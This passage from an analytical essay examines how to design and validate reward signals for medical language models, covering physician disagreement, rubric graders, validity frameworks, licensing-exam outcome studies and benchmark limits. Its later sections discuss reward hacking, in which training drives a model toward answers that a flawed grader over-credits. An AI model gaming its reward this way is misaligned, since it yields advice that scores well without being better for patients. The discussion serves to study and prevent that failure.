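GPT-5.4 was much better at explaining disagreements between physicians than at resolving them. Linzmayer and colleagues gave it the physicians' ratings and asked it to identify the question that divided them and choose a level. An emergency physician from outside the panel then reviewed 20 cases in which the ratings had spanned the whole scale. The reviewer scored the model's explanation of the disagreement at least 4 out of 5 in every case but agreed with its chosen level in only 10. In one case, a person had unequal pupils after a head injury.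 The reviewer and the model both identified the deciding question as whether the difference was new, but the reviewer chose the emergency department and the model chose monitoring at home. The result is only suggestive because it comes from one reviewer and 20 selected cases, but it supports rewarding a model for identifying the deciding question as well as for its final choice.

Reports of disagreement can also mislead a model. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 that the panel was split on 20 emergencies where the physicians had in fact been unanimous, it chose a less urgent level in six. Developers who train a model to account for divided opinion should therefore include clear emergencies with false reports of dissent, and reward the model for not lowering the urgency level.

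### Predicting physicians is not the same as treating a patient

A model that perfectly predicts a panel also reproduces the panel's errors and local habits. In the Canadian survey, geriatricians were far more willing than family doctors to prescribe warfarin for the woman who had fallen three times. A squared-error reward would teach a model to give a high figure for a panel of geriatricians and a low one for family doctors, but we couldn't tell from either figure which decision was better for her. Fitch and colleagues report a similar pattern in appropriateness panels, where physicians who perform a procedure rate it highest and primary care doctors rate it lowest. Mixing specialties reduces the influence of each one but can't correct a mistake they all share.

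Even a sound forecast of physicians' votes doesn't determine what the model should recommend. Recommending each plan as often as physicians choose it would be a poor solution, because two identical patients would then get different advice by chance. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* shows that current models instead usually repeat the same recommendation. Twenty-five physicians each chose between two reasonable recommendations in 50 ethical dilemmas, and in 24 of these neither option won more than 70% of the votes. The researchers also put each dilemma to each of 12 models ten times. The typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the dilemmas, and its consistency had almost no relation to how divided the physicians were.

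The models often acknowledged the values on both sides, and consistency is not a fault in itself. But a model with millions of users risks applying one set of priorities to all of them, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter a range of priorities. A model's advice should vary with the patient's circumstances and wishes, not at random.

### Leaving contested criteria out

A developer can also avoid the problem by not training on contested judgements. The case for this is that a wrong or arbitrary reward can do more harm than no reward, since training repeatedly reinforces the answer it favours.

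The closest experimental evidence comes from *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical rubrics with two AI graders. When the graders' ratings of an answer differed by more than a set fraction of the scale, the researchers replaced that answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its set, so that the answer had no effect on training.

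| Training graders | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Best single grader | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, averaged, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Dropping disputed answers improved results for both pairs of graders. With Gemini and DeepSeek, it removed only about 5% of the answers. The highest score may be inflated because GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, and the model may have learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. The result for Gemini and DeepSeek doesn't have this problem, but its lead over the best single grader is small. More importantly, two AI graders may disagree because one has made a mistake, so the experiment supports discarding unreliable scores but provides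 little evidence about cases where physicians have good reasons to differ.

Leaving those cases out could seriously limit what a model learns. AcuityBench classed about a third of its physician-rated cases as ambiguous, and a model trained only on the rest would get no practice at the decisions for which patients may most need careful advice. It might also answer contested cases with the confidence that suits clear ones. Dropping a whole answer also discards the parts physicians agree on. If they disagree about stopping warfarin, the developer can remove just that criterion and still reward the model for asking about head injuries and rejecting aspirin.

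### Matching the reward to the cause

Votes alone don't show why physicians disagree, so the developer also needs their reasons. Panellists could give these in a second round of ratings, each with a short written explanation, which would cost much less than a full meeting for every case.

Some votes will turn out to be mistakes. If several of the ten physicians who would stop anticoagulation believed that aspirin protects against stroke equally well, the developer should correct them and collect their votes again. Otherwise, a reward for predicting the panel's votes will teach the model to predict votes based on that misconception.

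If the physicians made different assumptions about a fact missing from the case, the developer can add that fact or reward the model for asking about it. Judging by the HealthBench grades, this could resolve some apparent disputes. The reward should favour questions whose answers would change the plan, such as whether the man's falls have a treatable cause, over a long list of routine ones. When waiting for an answer would be dangerous, the model should also say what to do in the meantime. For example, a man who is newly confused after hitting his head needs to go to hospital whether or not his family can remember his last blood test.

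When evidence is limited, an answer should earn credit for saying exactly what is unknown, for example that trials have not shown whether a patient who is stable on warfarin benefits from switching. A general statement that "medicine is uncertain" should earn no credit. Models may already be too tentative in conversation. Claude Opus 4.7 understated the urgency of 7% of AcuityBench's clear cases when it had to choose an urgency level and 26% when it replied freely. Rewarding every expression of doubt could make this worse.

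If the physicians disagree about values, the patient's wishes should usually decide between the acceptable plans. A developer could write two versions of the case with identical medical facts, including that the man bleeds easily. In one, he dreads another bleed more than a stroke. In the other, he has watched his brother live with a disabling stroke and would accept almost any risk of bleeding to avoid one. The reward would be high only if the model's advice differed between the two versions in line with his wishes, so a model that always gives the majority answer could not earn it. For the original case, which doesn't mention his wishes, the model would earn the reward by explaining the options and asking him what he prefers.

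This won't remove all disagreement. The dilemmas in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* already included what the patient or their representative wanted, and the physicians were still divided on about half of them. In such cases, the developer can give equal credit to each defensible plan and vary the reward only by how accurately the answer describes the risks and how well it fits the plan to the patient.

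## What evidence would show that a medical reward signal is valid?

After deciding how to reward answers about the 81-year-old man, a developer still has to show that training on that reward improves a model's advice. Neither high agreement between graders nor a sensible ranking of existing models would show this. Examination boards face a similar task when they justify using a score to license doctors, and a developer can use their methods.

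### Validity as an argument

Examiners used to speak of separate types of validity. A test had content validity if its questions represented the subject, criterion validity if its scores agreed with an outside standard, and construct validity if its scores behaved as a theory of the underlying ability predicted. In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick proposed treating all three as evidence about one thing, the meaning and use of a score. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) describes five sources of such evidence. The last column of the table applies them to a reward signal.

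| Source of evidence | What it covers | Example for a reward signal |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks and criteria represent the ability | Does the rubric cover doses as well as actions? |
| Response process | Whether the recorded score reflects the performance | Does the AI grader credit only criteria that the answer meets? |
| Internal structure | How the parts of the score relate, including reliability | Do two graders rank the same answers alike? |
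| Relationships with other variables | Whether the score goes with other measures as it should | Do physicians prefer answers with higher rewards? |
| Consequences | The effects of the assessment and of decisions based on it | Does training produce needless referrals? |

Messick's list gives little guidance on which evidence matters most. Michael Kane's later framework gives more, by following a score from the performance to the decision. The steps are to check whether the score captures the performance (scoring), whether other cases and examiners would give a similar result (generalisation), whether the result reflects real practice (extrapolation), and whether it justifies the decision, given the consequences. The argument can fail at any step, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. Kane advises stating the intended use first, then writing down its assumptions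 and testing the most doubtful ones.

Cook and Hatala use a medical test to illustrate why a measurement's intended use matters. The prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Yet doctors no longer recommend it widely for screening, because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help. It remains useful for monitoring a cancer after treatment. Similarly, a rubric score could be good enough to compare models but do harm when used as a reward.

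Calling an instrument "validated" therefore tells readers little unless the intended use is also stated. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup* examines a checklist for preparing a surgical robot. It concludes that the evidence supports using the checklist to give trainees feedback but does not yet justify using it to accredit them. For a reward signal, the claim to test might be that "training this model to raise this score will improve its advice to these patients without making dangerous errors more common".

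### The four steps in a licensing examination

Canada's licensing examinations provide an example. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) studied doctors who took a 20-case OSCE between 1993 and 1996 and had also taken a written examination with multiple-choice and key-features questions.

The board had trained physicians score each encounter by watching it and filling in a checklist for the case. The main threat to validity at this step is that an examiner may score too harshly (a "hawk") or too leniently (a "dove").

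Generalisation was weaker. The OSCE tested communication in only three or four cases, and communication scores had an average reliability of 0.41, compared with 0.66 for scores on gathering information from the patient. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a pass/fail decision on communication would need 10 to 14 cases.

To test extrapolation, researchers followed 3,424 doctors through their first 2 to 12 years of practice and counted the complaints that regulators upheld after investigation. Doctors whose communication score was two standard deviations lower had 38% more upheld complaints. Doctors who scored lower by a similar amount on the key-features questions had 51% more complaints overall and 77% more about quality of care. OSCE scores for gathering information and problem solving were not related to complaints.

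The score for gathering information was thus more reliable than the one for communication but did not predict later complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues suggest that key-features questions did better because their writers deliberately choose decisions where doctors make harmful mistakes. If so, rubrics should put the weight on those decisions rather than on thoroughness.

The decision step needs more than a correlation. Doctors in the bottom quarter for communication had one upheld complaint for every 23 years of practice, and those in the top quarter had one for every 40. But the 853 doctors in the bottom quarter had only 236 upheld complaints between them, so refusing to license the whole group would have excluded at least 617 doctors with no upheld complaints. The result supports testing communication and teaching those who do badly, but it doesn't establish where the pass mark should be.

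### Examination scores and patients' outcomes

Complaints are an indirect measure of care, so other researchers have looked at deaths. Two studies used doctors' scores on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE). Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014), in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, analysed 60,958 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure, all treated by doctors who had graduated from medical schools abroad. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, studied 150,907 Pennsylvania patients with five common conditions.

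In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) studied 6,898 newly trained hospitalists, doctors who care for hospital inpatients, using the exam that certifies American specialists in internal medicine. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM, 2025) reports a similar study of its newer continuous test, which gives doctors up to 30 open-book questions each quarter. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarises a study that used the same test and counted services of little benefit, such as PSA tests in men aged 75 or older.

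The studies report their results in different units. The last column converts them to one scale, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

| Study | Score | Outcome | Reported difference | Per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamblyn and colleagues | OSCE communication | Upheld complaints | 38% more for a score 2 standard deviations lower | 17% |
| Tamblyn and colleagues | Key-features questions | Upheld complaints | 51% more for a score 2 standard deviations lower | 23% |
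| Norcini and colleagues | USMLE Step 2 | Death in hospital | 4% lower risk per standard deviation | 4% |
| Abulela and colleagues | USMLE, all steps | Death in hospital | 6% lower odds per standard deviation | 6% |
| Gray and colleagues | Certification examination | Death within 7 days | 8.0% lower in top quarter than bottom | 3% |
| ABIM | Continuous test | Death within 7 days | 8% lower in top quarter than bottom | 3% |
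| Almanac | Continuous test | Any low-value service | 7.9% lower in top quarter than bottom | 3% |

The differences all favour doctors with higher scores, but the differences in deaths are small in absolute terms. About 2.7% of patients in Abulela and colleagues' study died in hospital, so 6% lower odds of death means about 1.6 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients.

These studies are observational, and none assigned patients to doctors at random. The Sheriff of Sodium's *Journal Club* (2024) makes two strong objections to an earlier analysis of the same Pennsylvania data. Many doctors treat each hospital patient, yet the analysis credits the outcome to one of them. High scores also help doctors get better training posts and jobs, which may be what improves care. Abulela and colleagues themselves attribute only about 5% of the variation in mortality to physicians and 12% to hospitals.

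Gray and colleagues' study avoids some of this criticism because it compares doctors within the same hospital and includes hospitalists, whom the earlier Pennsylvania analysis left out. But the doctors with higher scores may still have treated patients who were healthier in ways the records don't show. Another weakness of the ABIM study is that its patient outcomes came from the two years before the doctors took the test, so it didn't test whether scores predict later outcomes. On the other hand, Abulela and colleagues' data left out doctors who never passed all three parts of the USMLE, which probably makes the link with mortality look weaker than it is. Several of the researchers work for the organisations behind the examinations, and The Sheriff of Sodium points out that outsiders can't repeat the USMLE analysis without access to the scores.

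Gray and colleagues also examined the ratings that residency programmes gave the same doctors at the end of training. These ratings had no clear association with deaths or readmissions. But in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*, a study of 9,340 physicians, those with the lowest ratings for professionalism and communication were more likely to be in the group with the most patient complaints. A developer should likewise expect a reward to predict some outcomes and not others. For example, a reward that improves a model's medical knowledge may not improve how clearly the model tells a worried family to go to hospital.

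### Does the reward fit the answer?

For a reward signal, the scoring step concerns a single answer. The developer needs to know how closely the grader agrees with physicians on each criterion, after correcting for chance, and whether agreement is high on the criteria that matter most.

*A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports unusually high agreement between model graders and an expert. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases with 184 criteria, and an expert marked answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the same three models graded the answers, they matched the expert on 92.8% to 94.6% of the 552 marks. The expert counted 38% of the criteria as met. If the graders also counted 38% as met, chance agreement was about 53% and kappa was between 0.85 and 0.89, far above the 0.38 for pairs of physicians on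 HealthBench.

These figures overstate the graders' agreement with the expert, though, because whenever at least two graders disagreed with the expert, the criterion went back to the clinician, who could change the mark. Agreement with the revised marks is therefore not an independent test. A better design would have physicians mark new answers without seeing any AI grader's verdict. Jiang and colleagues also recommend finalizing the rubric before such a test and using answers that nobody has scored with it, because raters who have already revised a rubric to suit a set of answers will tend to agree about them.

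A single average can also hide failures on the most important criteria. In Ismail and colleagues' study, the models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only ten trivial criteria, and more than half of the critical criteria that every model missed came from one obstetric case. A developer should still report a grader's accuracy on critical criteria separately.

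Graders can agree perfectly on a rubric and still miss errors it doesn't mention. The developer therefore needs to test the reward on pairs of answers with known errors, like those in Farrow and colleagues' experiment, and report the results for each type of error. A reward that misses a tenfold overdose of warfarin fails this test.

### Enough cases, graders and kinds of patient

At the generalisation step, the developer has to show that a different set of graders would rank the answers in much the same way and that the results hold beyond the tested cases. On the reliability estimates for HealthBench, this could take seven physicians per item. The number of cases depends on how rare the feared error is. If a model makes no dangerous error in *n* independent cases, the true rate could, with 95% confidence, still be as high as roughly:

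upper limit = 3 / *n*

If a test of 300 cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be 1%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. If only 20 of those cases involve older people on anticoagulants, the exact limit for that group is about 14%. A good overall result gives little assurance about a small group, so the developer has to test important groups deliberately.

Region matters for the same reason. Most of the guidance behind Ismail and colleagues' rubrics is British or American, and they warn that it may not transfer to other health systems. The Japanese version of HealthBench exists because local medicine differs. A developer who trains one model for several countries needs cases and physicians from each, and should report the change after training separately for each country, because a gain in one could hide a loss in another.

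### Do benchmark scores carry over to real records?

Researchers who use medical benchmarks take extrapolation for granted more often than any other step. In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025), Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues argue that researchers have no good reason to assume that a licensing examination measures the same thing in a language model as in a person. Sixty of the 100 most cited papers on medical language models tested models on benchmarks built from medical examinations. The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, calls for developers to report evidence of construct validity.

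Alaa and colleagues tested their argument on MedQA, the set of American licensing questions. For each question, they took the drug or diagnosis in the correct answer and found ten notes in a hospital's records in which a doctor had recorded that drug or diagnosis in the plan. They then checked whether a model that answered the question correctly also got the matching real cases right:

α = probability of being right on a matched real case, given a correct MedQA answer

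If MedQA predicted real decisions perfectly, α would be 1, but it ranged from 0.29 to 0.56. Alaa and colleagues note that these values were little higher than each model's overall accuracy on the real cases, and conclude that a correct benchmark answer doesn't strongly predict a correct clinical decision.

A more informative comparison is with the cases that match questions the model got wrong. The last column gives the result for these cases, calculated from the reported figures on the assumption that the overall accuracy covers the same matched cases.

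| Model | MedQA | All real cases | Real cases after a correct MedQA answer | Real cases after a wrong MedQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% | 18% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% | 41% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% | 19% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

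For several models, a correct MedQA answer was a good predictor of whether the model would handle the same topic correctly in a real record. PMY MedLlama was right on the real record five times as often after a correct MedQA answer as after a wrong one. MedQA is much less useful for comparing models. Across the seven models, MedQA scores had almost no correlation with accuracy on real cases, so choosing the model with the highest MedQA score would have been little better than choosing at random.

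The experiment tested only seven older models, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, and a shared drug name is a loose way to match two patients. But the experiment shows that developers can test extrapolation at moderate cost. Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals run public benchmarks against their own records and publish only the validation results, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Hospitals could check a reward the same way, by testing whether it ranks answers about their patients as their clinicians do.

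### Right at the end, weak at the start

A high score for the final diagnosis can hide poor reasoning earlier in the case. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study, published in April 2026, in which Rao and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 published cases. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then the examination findings and test results. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that medical students scored each stage against the MSD Manual, a medical reference work.

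With all the information, the models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time. But every model failed to give an adequate differential diagnosis (a list of possible diseases) more than 80% of the time. The models received the next set of findings even after a poor list, so leaving out a disease did not harm the final answer. In practice, a doctor may never order the test for a disease that isn't on the list.

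The 80% failure rate sounds worse than it is. Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* explains that a response counted as a failure unless it was completely correct. This rule is hardest on questions with many parts. If a differential diagnosis had six parts and a model got each one right 75% of the time, independently, it would fail 82% of the time. Doctors might often fail by this standard too. In the emergency cases that Brodeur and colleagues studied, raters accepted a very close diagnosis, and o1 did better than two physicians. They found that its lead was largest "where there is the least information available", as quoted by epocrates.

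Rao and colleagues wanted a score that would expose lopsided performance, and called it PrIME-LLM. HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) defines it as the area of a polygon whose corners show accuracy in five domains of reasoning. If the five spokes are evenly spaced, the area as a share of its maximum is:

score = (*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5

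where *a*₁ to *a*₅ are the accuracies. On this formula, a model with 95% in four domains and 50% in the other scores 0.73. A model with 86% in all five, the same average, scores 0.74. The area therefore hides a weak domain almost as well as an average does. The models' scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78, which looks like a wider spread than their overall accuracy of 81% to 90%, but squaring those accuracies gives 0.66 to 0.81. Reporting each domain separately is more informative.

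*Large Language Models and Clinical Reasoning* (Hall, 2026) reports that the models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude 4.5 Opus. Newer models exist, so some of these failure rates may already be out of date. The training problem remains, because if the reward counts only the final diagnosis, a model that is right nine times in ten has little left to gain, and training does not directly reward a better early list of possible diagnoses. 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic uncertainty* adds that failures in differential diagnosis and management were more common for young and middle-aged adults than for other patients, although 29 cases are too few to be sure.

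### From the model's answer to the person using it

Even a model that handles real records well may not help the person who consults it. AIhub's *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bean and colleagues in which language models giving medical help scored 95% in evaluation and 34% in use. The lower figure comes from volunteers who consulted the models about written scenarios, not real patients, but it still shows how much can go wrong between a model's knowledge and a person's decision. Someone may leave out an important symptom, or read good advice and not follow it. A benchmark that supplies every relevant fact and scores the model's text assumes that neither happens. The article proposes that developers state such assumptions alongside each benchmark.

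A tool's own score doesn't show how much the tool will help doctors. In the results that Brodeur and colleagues used for comparison, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two to seven points higher than those without it, and far below the newer o1 working alone, though part of the gap with o1 comes from the change of model. These results also come from written cases, and Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials in patient care.

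*Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* points out that some systems with strong results on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have helped patients. It concludes that benchmarks should be used to select candidates for further study, not to justify deployment.

The most direct test of a reward would randomly assign people to use the model from before or after training on that reward, then compare what they do. Deaths are usually too rare to serve as the outcome. A trial would need roughly 150,000 patients in each group to detect a difference of 1.6 deaths per 1,000 patients, the size of the USMLE effect. A developer could instead measure decisions, such as whether people who take anticoagulants go to hospital after a head injury and whether people with minor complaints stay away.

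### Why training demands more than testing

Cook and Hatala stress that evidence of validity applies only to the purpose, context and group of learners for which it was collected. Training changes the group, because the developer checks the grader on answers from one version of the model, then uses the grader to produce a version that writes different answers.

Suppose a grader judges 95% of ordinary answers correctly but always overmarks one kind of long, list-like answer. If such answers make up 1% of all answers before training, the grader is right about 94% of the time and would pass a validation study. Training then makes the overmarked answers more common. Once they make up 60% of all answers, the same grader is right only 38% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this kind of decline in their weaker grader, which increasingly credited answers for criteria they did not meet.

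Reliability can also fall as training makes answers more alike, even if the grader makes no more errors than before. If the variance in answer quality and the grader's error variance are both 1, the scores have a reliability of 0.5. If training reduces the variance in quality to 0.25, reliability falls to 0.2, and the ranking of answers depends mostly on grader error.

Careful rubrics reduce these risks but don't remove them. Ismail and colleagues suggest that their expert-written criteria, each scored separately, would be less open to reward hacking than a reward model whose reasons nobody can inspect, but they did not train a model to test this. In the studies that did train one, separately scored criteria still rewarded longer and less appropriate answers.

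A developer therefore has to repeat the validation during training, using answers from the current version of the model. Some of the criteria should stay out of the reward, as the physicians' consensus criteria did in the ProRubric experiment. Physicians should also compare the model's answers to the same questions before and after training, without seeing the rubric or knowing which answer is which, and should record dangerous errors separately from their preference. If they truly prefer the trained model 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. The panel has to include the specialties that will use the model, because surgeons and family physicians reached very different verdicts on Nagar and colleagues' model. Those physicians compared the model with GPT-5 rather than with its version from before training, so their verdicts don't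 show what training changed.

The decision to train then rests on all of this evidence, including any evidence of harm. *Using Kane's validity framework to examine the implications of feedback* counts effects on society among the consequences of an assessment. For a reward, these effects would include crowded emergency departments if training taught a model to send everyone to hospital.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Evidence now available | Gap in that evidence |
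|---|---|---|---|
| The score fits the answer | Chance-corrected agreement with physicians on each criterion, using new answers | On HealthBench's consensus criteria, GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other; Ismail and colleagues report 93% to 95% agreement on five cases | Physicians agree only modestly on HealthBench, and the five-case marks were not independent of the graders |
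| The score falls when an answer is dangerous | Pairs of answers with known errors of each type | Farrow and colleagues found that HealthBench scores barely register wrong doses and thresholds | A grader that catches these errors without many false alarms |
| Other graders and cases would give similar results | Several physicians per answer and enough cases for each important group | One physician's HealthBench grade has a reliability of about 0.39 | Repeat grades by the same physician, and more grades on case-specific criteria |
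| A higher reward means a better answer | Held-out criteria and blind comparison by physicians before and after training | Held-out scores fell in the ProRubric experiment; AI judges without the rubric preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained model | Physicians' own blind comparison of the two versions |
| The gain holds in every region and patient group | Separate results for each, before and after training | Japanese and Chinese studies of grading; 2 Minute Medicine reports differences by age in 29 cases | The effect of training on each group |
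| The gain reaches people who use the model | Randomised comparison of the versions before and after training | AIhub cites a fall from 95% to 34% when people used models; GPT-4 raised doctors' scores only slightly | A link between a rise in reward and better decisions or outcomes |
| The score stays valid as the model changes | Repeated checks during training by graders who play no part in the reward | Mahmoud and colleagues tracked a growing share of false credit with a weak grader | Checks by physicians, over more than one training run |
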